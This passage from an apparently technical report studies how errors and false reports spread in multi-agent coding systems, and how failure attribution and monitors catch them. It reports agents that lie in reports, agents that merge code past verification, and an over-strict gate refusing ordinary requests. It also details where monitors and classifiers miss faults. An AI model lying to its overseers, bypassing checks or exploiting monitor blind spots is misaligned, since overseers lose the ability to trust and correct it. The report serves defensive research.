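Comparing reports can expose a false one only where they overlap. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Because the scouts observed some of the same things, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Newer models generally handled the lies better. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. But an orchestrator that divides a coding task efficiently removes most of the overlap. If only the helper has examined the counters, no other report can contradict what it says about them, so the orchestrator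 has to check the code itself.

Li and colleagues found seven runs in which agents merged changes after the verification step, so nobody had checked the final code. In another 17 runs, a verifier's result never came back.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second agent is a weaker check on the first if both run on the same model. Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance", meaning they tend to act alike in situations where different people would do different things. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a Git branch named `mvp-game-loop`. In another experiment, more than half of the agents in a swarm chose one of two kinds of project, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

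Agents in one coding system usually have even more in common, since the orchestrator writes their briefs and they read the same repository. If the helper takes "client" to mean an IP address, a reviewer running on the same model may make the same assumption and approve the code.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of defects. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss exactly the same defects, both miss 20%, and the second review adds nothing. A company can estimate where its reviewers fall between these two cases by giving both the same code with known defects and counting how many both miss.

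Low variance also helps, because agents on the same model are less likely to make clashing choices. Two of them may both decide, without discussing it, that a storage fault should raise an error. Chacón Sartori needed explicit instructions to make one agent prefer lists and the other dictionaries. Low variance can therefore reduce assumption mismatches while making it harder to detect an assumption that every agent shares and the user doesn't.

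Using a different model for the checker should make shared mistakes less common, but the evidence for mixed teams is limited. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. These teams did the whole task together, so the results are weak evidence about using a different model only as a reviewer. A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as starting a second server, avoids the problem of shared mistakes.

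### Checks for each failure

The most useful rule against false statements is that a report should include evidence the receiver can check. The helper would give the command it ran, the output, and the version of the code it tested, instead of writing "all servers share the counters". The output would show only one server, so the orchestrator could see that the test didn't support the claim. Khatua and colleagues recommend something similar for agents working in separate copies of a repository. An agent could paste a new function's signature into a message so that the other agent doesn't have to trust a description.

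The orchestrator can't repeat every test, but it can repeat those that other agents are about to rely on and label everything else it passes on as unverified. If a statement later proves false, the harness can use the log to find every agent that received it, so the orchestrator can have their work rechecked. Correcting only the helper's code would leave the wrong promise in the documentation.

Evidence of this kind wouldn't have prevented the outage problem, because neither agent said anything false. Agents need to settle such choices before they start. For a function that one agent writes and another calls, a short interface agreement could look like this:

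```
increment(key)
  returns:        this minute's count, including this request
  store offline:  raises StoreOffline
  written by:     /root/limiter/storage
  called by:      /root/limiter
```

Whoever writes the agreement still has to think of outages. A standard list of questions for every interface would help, covering what a function returns, what it does on failure, and which units it uses. Subagents could also list their assumptions in their reports, as the sample form does for briefs, so the orchestrator can compare them.

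Tests should cover the points where agents' work meets. In the example, the test subagent would switch off the store, send a request and check that an engineer receives an alert. The test has to run on the combined code. If it replaces the helper's function with a stand-in that raises an error, it will pass even if the real function doesn't raise one.

Running closely related tasks in sequence, as Cognition's Yan prefers, would let the limiter subagent read the helper's finished function and see that it returns 0. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem, because a warning sent during parallel work often arrives after the other agent has written the conflicting code. Scheduling works only if the predictions of what each task will touch are correct and the agents stay within those limits. A schedule based only on which files the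 agents edit would miss the outage problem if they never edited the same file.

### What would show how common each failure is

Li and colleagues' count is the closest thing to a measured rate for coding products. They found five missing interface agreements in 1,062 runs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 1.1%. That range doesn't account for mismatches the annotators couldn't see, and all three products now have newer models or versions.

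Xia and colleagues say that to measure assumption mismatches in practice, researchers need records of parallel work from before anyone reviews or repairs it. These should include the agents' shared starting code, each agent's separate changes, and the intermediate states. Researchers could then test the changes alone and together, as in the Django experiment. Existing tests would miss cases like the outage, so people who hadn't seen the agents' tests would also have to write new tests for every function that one agent wrote and another called.

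To measure error propagation, researchers would compare each checkable statement in subagents' reports with the code as it stood when the agent wrote the report. They would count how many statements were false, how many of the false ones another agent relied on, and how many of those caused a defect in the finished code. Suppose 200 of 10,000 statements are false, other agents rely on 60, and 10 defects remain after testing. A company that looked only at the 10 defects might wrongly conclude that its agents report accurately, because its tests are catching most of their mistakes.

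The study should also run the same tasks with a single agent, because one agent working alone can still rely on its own false conclusions or contradict its earlier choices. Only the difference in errors between the two arrangements can be attributed to dividing the work. If false statements caused most of that difference, checking reports as they arrive would be worthwhile. If mismatched assumptions caused most of it, the company should put more effort into interface agreements and tests of the combined code, because even a careful reader would find little wrong with the messages.

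## Whether a log shows which message caused a failure

A complete record of the agents' messages is worth keeping only if someone can find the cause of a failure in it. Researchers call this task failure attribution. A person or a model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and the step responsible. In the rate limiter example, the cause is the orchestrator's brief to the limiter subagent, in which the orchestrator changed "each API key" to "per client". The change is easy to see in a short example, but a real log can run to hundreds of steps, most of them commands and file contents, and the reader doesn't know which phrase to look for.

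### The counterfactual test

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that several later studies adopted. Take a failed run and replace one agent's action at one step with a correct one. Leave everything before that step unchanged and let the agents continue from there. If the run now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error. A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest:

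decisive step = the smallest *t* for which correcting the action at step *t* turns failure into success

In the rate-limit task, correcting the orchestrator's brief, the limiter subagent's brief to the helper, or the helper's code would probably be enough to prevent the failure. The failure is attributed to the orchestrator's brief because that brief came first.

The test does not work when several mistakes are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the orchestrator had passed on "API key" correctly, but the limiter subagent and the helper had each written a check that counts by IP address. Correcting only one check would not prevent the failure, so neither mistake counts as decisive, although both checks are wrong.

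Sometimes agents' actions cause harm only in combination. In the earlier outage example, the helper's function returned 0 when the store was offline, while the limiter subagent's code checked for an error. Changing either function would fix the problem, so the rule assigns responsibility to whichever agent wrote its code first. That order is incidental, and it may be unclear when agents work in parallel. Zhang and colleagues wrote their definition for systems in which one agent acts at a time.

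Failures caused by omissions are also hard to trace to a step in the log, because there may be no wrong action to replace. For these failures, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels the point where the agent gave up. In the rate-limit task, nobody asked what a client was, and no single step in the log corresponds to that omission.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which attributes a failure to the step where it became inevitable. If a later agent was responsible for catching a mistake, that is the step where the agent missed it. If the orchestrator was responsible for checking the finished code against the user's request, the failure would be attributed to that check. Both rules point to the orchestrator, but this one suggests improving its review rather than its briefs.

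### The 2025 benchmarks

To test whether models could do this work, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm designed most of the systems, and people designed one, Magentic-One. The tasks were questions that required web searches, files and some code, but no changes to a repository.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each log, then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. This took about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

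Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs for the mistake in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or repeatedly picked which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages results across both kinds of system, and across runs where GPT-4o did and did not have the correct answer to the original question.

| Search method | Correct agent | Correct step |
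|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| By halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model identify the responsible agent, but it did worse than chance at identifying the decisive step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Across many failures, however, each method correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that was most often responsible. A company with hundreds of failures might therefore learn that its orchestrator's briefs need work, even if it can't trust the diagnosis of any one failure.

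In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every error in a trace and name its type. Their 148 OpenTelemetry traces contained 841 errors, and 30 of the traces came from coding tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located 54.6% of the errors in the research traces and 23.8% in the coding traces. It got both the location and the type right for 18.3% of the errors in the research traces and 5.0% in the coding traces. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to read.

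Even a complete list of errors wouldn't show which one caused the failure, because many errors do no harm. The coding traces came from a single agent, so they contained no delegation messages.

### What newer methods and models can do

Both benchmarks used older models, and later scores on Who&When are higher. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) found the correct step in 33.7% of the Who&When logs by halving the log, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 36.2% for a method based on causal inference, but still recommends keeping people involved in failure attribution.

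*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) concentrates on handoffs. A model estimates which earlier steps each step depended on. For each step, it then examines up to two of these sources and judges whether the receiving agent used them faithfully, misread them, passed on an error they contained, or repaired one. In the rate-limit task, the error in the orchestrator's brief would count as new and the limiter subagent's error as inherited. These judgments inform a final reading of the whole log, which can overrule them.

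Guo and colleagues tested eight methods on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and its larger successor, Who&When Pro. In all five groups of runs, their own method was best or tied for best at finding the step that caused the failure. It beat reading the log all at once by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points. Information about dependencies between steps gave mixed results alone, while the judgments about handoffs added 2.4 to 3.4 points. The parent links in a trace can therefore guide a reader to the right messages, but someone still has to compare what those messages mean.

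Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs, including 44 by SWE-Agent, which fixes bugs in real repositories. An agent that could search the complete log found the step that caused the failure in 29.6% of those 44 runs, and in 34.1% when it could also rerun the system from a suspected step. Both figures are for an investigator that knows the correct result. SWE-Agent is a single agent with separate functions for planning and editing, so these runs had no subagents.

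Early mistakes may be the hardest to find. In runs of Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator, Chen and colleagues' method located 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad brief is usually an early mistake, and its effects may appear much later.

The scores need some caution. Who&When Pro consists of runs in which researchers planted one error, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on another benchmark, AFTraj. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors and worse on natural ones, so their ranking depended on the mix of the two. Partly because coding logs are longer and noisier than those in Who&When, *TrajAudit* (2026) introduced 102 failed coding runs, each labelled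 with its earliest decisive step.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels altogether. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the system to the moment before that step, insert the new action, and let the original agent finish the task five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo:

effect of the correction = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

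The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Of 13 recent models tested on 62 failures, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate most, by 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra raised it by 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 by 36.1, although Fable wasn't running at its highest reasoning effort. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Current models can therefore often propose a repair that works, even in runs with a median length of 59 steps. But the runs came from single agents doing office tasks such as refunds, and a repair can work even if it isn't made at the step where the problem began.

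### One failure, two logs

Suppose the developer investigating the complaint about the rate limiter has a log containing the user's request, the finished code and every subagent's report, but no delegation messages. The helper reported to the limiter subagent that "requests are counted by IP address". The limiter subagent told the orchestrator only that the limiter was finished. A second version of the log also contains every delegation message, both as sent and as received.

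| Possible explanation | With reports only | With delegation messages too |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a limit per address | No, the request mentions API keys | No |
| The orchestrator ignored a report about IP addresses | No, the report it received doesn't mention them | No |
| The orchestrator changed the wording | Possible | Yes, its brief has "per client" |
| The limiter subagent changed the wording | Possible | No, it repeated the phrase it received |
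| The harness cut or altered a brief | Possible | No, the sent and received copies have the same instruction |
| The helper ignored a clear brief | Possible | No, its brief was vague |
| The test subagent ignored a clear brief | Possible | No, its brief was vague too |
| The helper would have counted by address anyway | Possible | Possible |

The delegation messages rule out four explanations and confirm one, so the developer can start with the orchestrator's briefs.

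When Chen and colleagues removed the information each agent had received, across their whole collection, and left only the agents' outputs and the system description, accuracy in identifying the step responsible for a failure fell from 30% to 19%. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 56%. They also judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They removed standing instructions and earlier conversation as well as delegation messages, so the missing delegation messages account for only some of the drop in accuracy.

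The last row of the table shows why even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence, a general problem that Wang and colleagues note in their survey. The log shows what the helper did with a vague brief, but somebody has to rerun the helper with a clear brief to find out what it would have done differently, if anything.

### Changing one step and running again

The developer could restore the system to the moment before the orchestrator briefed the limiter subagent, change "per client" to "per API key" in that brief, and let the agents continue. Suppose nine of ten runs then produce a correct limiter, compared with four of ten with the original brief. That would be good evidence that the wording mattered. A single successful rerun would be weak evidence, since the original brief also worked four times.

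Researchers use the same idea to train models that diagnose failures. *AgenTracer* (2025) started with runs from six multi-agent frameworks. In failed runs, it looked for the step whose correction would make the run succeed. In successful runs, it introduced a fault at one step and kept the result if the run then failed, so the decisive step was already known. It used the resulting set of more than 2,000 labelled examples to train a small model to identify the responsible agent and step from the log.

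The quality of such labels depends on how faithfully the replay preserves what came before the changed step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that Who&When Pro criticizes AgenTracer for regenerating the whole run, which may change earlier steps as well. Who&When Pro instead reuses the recorded steps before the planted error. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the replay methods they reviewed measured how closely the restored run matched the original.

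#### What the log must contain

A replay needs the exact model versions, the sampling settings, the full text each agent received, the results of every tool call, and the version of every file at the chosen step. Up to that step, the harness can return the recorded tool results. After that, the agents may run commands they didn't run the first time, so they need a working copy of the repository and any servers it depends on. The developer must also be able to edit the brief, which isn't possible if the provider delivers it encrypted.

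Whole runs are expensive to repeat, and a repeat can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore edits the context at a single decision point. For the rate limiter, the developer could give the helper's model its recorded prompt with only "client" changed to "API key", and see which value its code uses to count requests. This test takes minutes, but it can't show whether a later agent would have broken the code again.

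#### Why a rerun may differ

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text. A provider may also have retired the model version that produced the original text.

Turning off randomness doesn't guarantee an identical run. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A busy server processes requests in changing groups, which can alter the order of additions. A tiny difference may then change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything the agent writes afterwards can change. Du and Chen got exact repeats by running the models themselves and processing one request at a time on an otherwise idle server.

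The software around the model can cause differences too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program in place of a model to test restored copies of 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original.

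Someone who compared the copies only with each other would have concluded that the replay was accurate. A developer should therefore replay the unedited run and compare it with the log before changing a brief. If the replay doesn't match the log exactly, the developer can still compare success rates over many runs, as in the example with nine and four successes.

### What Audita can certify

Du and Chen designed Audita for disputes in which the parties have reason to blame each other, such as an accident involving robots from several companies. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. Audita seals them into a record that nobody can change unnoticed. After a failure, it discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome and grades the rest:

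responsibility = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

*X* is a minimal set of messages that, if changed, would have prevented the failure, and *W* is a set of other messages that Audita has to hold fixed while testing that change. The vertical bars stand for the number of messages in each set. An agent receives the highest grade of any set *X* that includes one of its messages.

Grading each agent's responsibility for the outcome works in the two cases where a search for a single culprit fails. With two separate checks by IP address, both have to change to alter the outcome, so each agent gets a grade of 1/2. In the outage example, changing either function is enough, so each agent gets 1. The grades don't have to add up to 1.

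Audita reports a cause only after rerunning the system without it and confirming that the failure becomes less likely. It also separates causing a failure from breaking a duty. If the helper's only duty was to follow its brief, the helper would be judged involved but not at fault. If its duties included asking about ambiguous words, the verdict would change. In one test, Du and Chen changed only the duties, and this reversed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases.

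The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Somebody can rerun every component exactly.
- Agents influence each other only through the recorded channel.
- Nobody has stolen a signing key.

Coding teams don't usually meet the first two conditions. With hosted models, Audita can only estimate the effect of a change from repeated runs. Agents also influence each other through shared files. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some responsibility but didn't assign it to the wrong agents.

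In a team of agents solving mathematics problems, Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.16 to 0.17, compared with 0.59 for a language model that read the log. At least 95% of the failures had two contributing agents, usually because one made a mistake and another failed in its duty to catch it. Audita assigned no responsibility for 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, whereas the language model always named somebody, even though its instructions allowed it to answer "NONE".

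Most of this advantage comes from rerunning the system. On the fixed logs in Who&When, which can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the correct agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for ordinary searches using the same model. Audita's computing time doubles with each additional suspect message, and it can handle about eight within a second.

### A trial with real coding teams

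None of these studies compares how well programmers diagnose failures in orchestrated coding systems with and without the delegation messages. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) could serve as a model for part of such a trial. It contains 275 runs, each with known faults or none, pairs faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input, and removes every sign of the planted fault before anyone diagnoses it. Researchers could plant rewordings such as "per client" in a coding system's briefs, using a tool like the one in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026). They should also include natural failures, because planted ones may be easier to recognize, and some failures in which every message was correct.

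One group of programmers would receive the user's request, the code and the reports. Another would also receive the delegation messages, and a third could replay runs as well. All would have equal time. Each programmer would name a cause and propose a change to the system, such as a new instruction for the orchestrator or a different model for the helper. The researchers would score the change by whether it prevented similar failures in new runs, compared with runs of the unchanged system. They would need about 170 failures in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful diagnoses from 50% to 65%.

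If the delegation messages produced most of the improvement, a company would have good reason to record them by default. If programmers improved only when they could replay runs, it would probably also be worth keeping model versions, tool results and snapshots of the repository, because the messages alone would rarely lead to the right fix.

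## What monitors reading the messages can catch

A monitor could flag the phrase "per client" while the agents are still working, but only if it can compare the phrase with the user's request. Catching other faults requires comparing the messages with other texts.

### What a monitor has to read

Some monitors read one message at a time. Others read one agent's whole run, including its commands and their output, or the texts of several agents together. The faults in the rate-limit example need different amounts of reading:

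| Fault | What the monitor has to read | Earliest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A brief leaves a compulsory field empty | The brief | Before delivery |
| "Each API key" becomes "per client" | The brief and the user's request | Before delivery |
| The helper tests one server and reports that "all servers share the counters" | The report and the helper's commands | When the report arrives |
| The helper returns 0 during an outage, but the limiter subagent expects an error | Both agents' code or stated assumptions | When the second agent has made its choice |
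| The orchestrator drops the finding about the company's monitoring program | The subagent's report and the closing answer | Before the user gets the answer |

A monitor that follows only the helper would miss the change to "per client", because the helper's code would match its brief. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized.

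The outage problem is harder still, because each function is acceptable on its own. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes that, in general, a group of agents can have dangerous properties that none of its members has. According to a footnote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, all current monitoring protocols known to Anderson follow agents individually.

Comparing every agent with every other soon takes a lot of computation, because five agents make 10 pairs but 1,000 make 499,500. A coding system can reduce the number by comparing only agents whose code interacts, such as the agent that writes a function and the agent whose code calls it.

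Checking a message before delivery can prevent wasted work, but the recipient has to wait, and a false alarm holds up a good instruction. A later review can use the finished code and everything the other agents wrote. The monitor can catch conflicting assumptions only after both agents have made them.

### Checks with fixed rules

The simplest monitor searches each handoff message for words that should have been passed on. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, has a coding example of an omission this would have caught. Claude Opus 4.8 was leading work on an agent that reviews documents for compliance. Its instructions said that attached files would arrive in a field called `file_data`, but its brief to the coding subagent left out the name. The subagent wrote code that looked for `content`, `data` or `b64`, so the finished agent never read the contract it was supposed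 to review.

The researchers classified such a failure as a handoff loss if the orchestrator had the field name but no call to a subagent contained it, and as an implementation error if a subagent received the name and still got the code wrong. They applied this test to finished runs, but a harness could run the same check before it delivers a brief.

A search for "API key" would catch the orchestrator's paraphrase in the same way, along with many harmless ones. But it would still pass a brief that keeps the words and changes their meaning. Sun and colleagues found handoffs that turned an expired exception into a precedent for continuing, and a handoff could do this while keeping every important word.

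Rules can also check the result against the request. In an experiment in *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator briefed two workers and a third agent, which combined the workers' proposals into one decision, such as the settings for a new supplier's account. The orchestrator quoted each of the user's requirements word for word and translated it into a condition that a program could evaluate. The harness discarded any condition whose quotation wasn't in the request, then checked the final decision against the rest. If the decision broke a condition, the third agent had one chance to correct it before the system gave up.

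The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 48 invented office tasks in which nobody tampered with the messages.

| Handoff and check | Correct decision | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured text, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Structured text, checked by a language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Orchestrator's list of conditions, checked by code | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
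| Researchers' correct list of conditions, checked by code | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Checks by code and checks by a language model both prevented most of the bad decisions, mainly by stopping the system from deciding at all. Compared with structured text without a check, the check by code used 1.22 times as many tokens, and the check by a language model used 1.52 times as many.

With the correct list of requirements, no bad decision got through, so the remaining errors came from how the orchestrator read the request. Its own list included the most important requirement only 80.9% of the time.

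The approach didn't help every model. With gpt-oss-20b, a requirement was broken in 2.8% of undisturbed runs that used structured text without a check, and in 11.1% of those that used a digitally signed version of the list. With gemma-4-12b, the figures were 8.3% and 16.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model which already handles requirements well may gain nothing from translating them into conditions, but they didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

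A stricter gate that examined the list itself, including whether it was complete, refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b. At those rates, it would stop a coding team's good work several times a day.

Most coding requirements can't be written as a condition on a few settings. The closest equivalent for the rate limiter is an executable test, such as one that sends requests from one address using two keys.

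### Monitors trained on past runs

A trained monitor learns from examples, so nobody has to write a rule for each fault. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a team's run as it unfolds. After each step, the monitor either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and identifies the step and agent at fault.

Training began with pairs of nearly identical records. In each pair, one record stopped just before the decisive error, so the right answer was to continue. The other included the error, so the right answer was to raise an alarm. A second stage rewarded the monitor for naming the correct step and agent.

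On runs held back from training, Zhang and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm in 2.4% of the sound runs and found the exact faulty step in 59.5% of the failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model working from instructions, found 54.0% of the faulty steps but raised alarms in 43.2% of the sound runs. Of the ten monitors they compared, only their own kept false alarms below 20% while finding at least half of the faulty steps.

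The trained monitor's advantage may be smaller on real projects, because the coding runs came from short programming exercises and the researchers had planted some of the errors. On a separate collection of failed runs, the monitor found the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1, so at least part of what it learned carries over.

Another approach needs no examples of failure. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) fitted small statistical models to healthy runs and raised an alarm when an agent's text, tool use or timing departed from the usual pattern. The check took less than a millisecond per step. But when a monitor fitted to one model's runs was moved to another model, it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs, and it worked again only after Dubey refitted it. A company that changes its subagents' model would need to collect healthy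 runs again.

Such a monitor also needs time to detect a change. When Dubey applied it to the AgentForesight runs, with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 4.8% of the failures. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the error.

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, extended the idea to a whole team of agents. One network learns the normal sequence of measurements across the agents, such as how long each takes and how many tokens it uses. Another learns the normal sequence of what they write, and a third combines the two. If the networks reconstruct a new run badly, the system flags it as abnormal and passes the log to language-model agents, which can dismiss the alarm or identify the agent where the problem began.

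This kind of monitor could detect a subagent that repeats itself or strays from its task. The phrase "per client" would be harder to flag because it appears in both good and bad briefs. If agents often used it in the healthy runs, the monitor would treat it as normal.

### Language models with written instructions

A language model can compare meanings, which a fixed rule can't, but it makes more mistakes on the cases a rule covers. Chen and colleagues gave their code check and a language model the same 61 bad decisions, from runs where they had tampered with what the agents read. The code check flagged 78.7% and the language model 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without tampering, the language model's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the code check's.

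Dubey's comparison shows why a team might still want both an LLM judge and a statistical monitor. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as a judge, caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which a tool returned corrupted content. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted content in that set of runs but was weaker on other kinds of failure.

| Monitor | Faults caught | False alarms | Cost |
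|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model (Zhang and colleagues) | Exact step in 59.5% of failed runs | 2.4% of sound runs | One small-model call per step |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with instructions (Zhang and colleagues) | Exact step in 54.0% of failed runs | 43.2% of sound runs | One large-model call per step |
| Statistical monitor (Dubey) | 54% of failed runs | 17% of healthy runs | Under a millisecond per step |
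| Fixed checks (Dubey) | 60% of failed runs, or 96% with a check for missing steps | None in 63 healthy runs | No model call |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge (Dubey) | 54.8% of faults | 5.2% | One model call per check |

The two groups of results come from different tasks, so only rows from the same study can be compared. Dubey's fixed checks did well because they had something exact to verify. One recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the figures its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. A similar rule could reject the claim that "all servers share the counters" unless the helper had run a command that started two servers.

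Most of Dubey's evidence comes from agents' own runs, with many faults introduced deliberately. None of these tests measured how often a monitor notices that one coding agent has loosened a requirement when briefing another.

The cost of running a language-model monitor depends mostly on how much it reads. The rate-limit task has eight delegation messages and reports. If each were 500 tokens long and the monitor read it alongside the user's request, it would read fewer than 5,000 tokens in total. A monitor that reread an agent's whole run after each of 50 steps could process millions of tokens, as with the repeated prompts in the earlier example, although providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

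### What Claude Code checks at a handoff

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier already compares delegated tasks with the user's messages. When an agent tries to start a subagent, the classifier reads those messages and the agents' tool calls, and it can refuse the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the subagent's report but still delivers the report.

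These are the right texts for catching "per client", but the classifier is instructed to look for actions that destroy data, leak secrets or go beyond what the user authorized. A request to write a counter does none of these. In the version Anthropic describes, edits to files inside the project don't go to the classifier, partly because developers can review them in version control, so the line that reads `request.remote_address` would go into the code without the classifier checking it.

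The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass decides whether to block an action and leans towards blocking. A slower pass, which reasons before it answers, then reviews only what the first one flagged.

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

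In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize overwriting the branch's history. A monitor for lost constraints would probably make similar mistakes, because interpreting "per client" also requires judging how much a person's words cover.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool output from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic also found that including this material made the classifier worse at spotting unauthorized actions. A monitor looking for false reports would need the same material, which is a good reason to run it separately from the classifier.

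### A thousand agents behind one gateway

In the largest published example of a monitored team, 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing a proof that a computer can check line by line (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They used about a third of the output tokens that dozens of agents had needed for Anthropic's first such proof in September.

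Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem, along with 47 smaller results from the September proof. One agent led 999 helpers. Helpers were to ask the lead if a task was unclear, but the agents otherwise had to organize themselves.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a virtual machine without internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway, which carried requests to the model, the shared Git repository and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes for each other and record finished work.

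A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed all of the team's actions afterwards. These checks covered more than auto mode's, which let ordinary edits through. The checks also covered some of the agents' communication, because agents posted notes to the database by running shell commands, which the classifier could examine first.

The separate sandboxes also help an auditor. One agent's work could reach another only through the gateway, so a single program could record every exchange. This is the boundary interception described earlier, on a much larger scale.

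But checking each command can't show whether a thousand agents are working sensibly together. In Anthropic's first attempts at the September proof, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, even though each command may have been reasonable at the time. Anthropic solved the problem with a platform that showed which statements still needed proof, and in the later run the agents kept track of the project through the database.

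Bad messages could also do unusually little harm in this task because, unlike the rate limiter, it had a grader that would catch the resulting errors. If a helper wrote in the database that it had proved a statement when it hadn't, other agents might waste hours, but the proof checker would reject the gap. People had fixed the 60 statements in advance, so no agent could loosen one and still satisfy the grader.

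### When faults are rare

Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 messages, of which 20 are faulty. A monitor catches 90% of the faulty messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

real alarms = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alarms = 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The monitor raises about 118 alarms, and only 18 of them, or 15%, are real. It also misses two faulty messages. The result depends heavily on how common the faults are:

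| Faulty messages in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

A company should therefore estimate its own fault rate before it buys or builds a monitor, for instance by comparing a few hundred briefs with the requests they came from. The loss rates in the delegation studies were far above 20 in 10,000, but those studies used tasks with constraints that were easy to lose.

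The alarms could be worth having even when only 15% of them identify real faults. If a person needs five minutes to examine each one, 118 alarms take about ten hours, or 33 minutes for each real fault. Reading all 10,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours.

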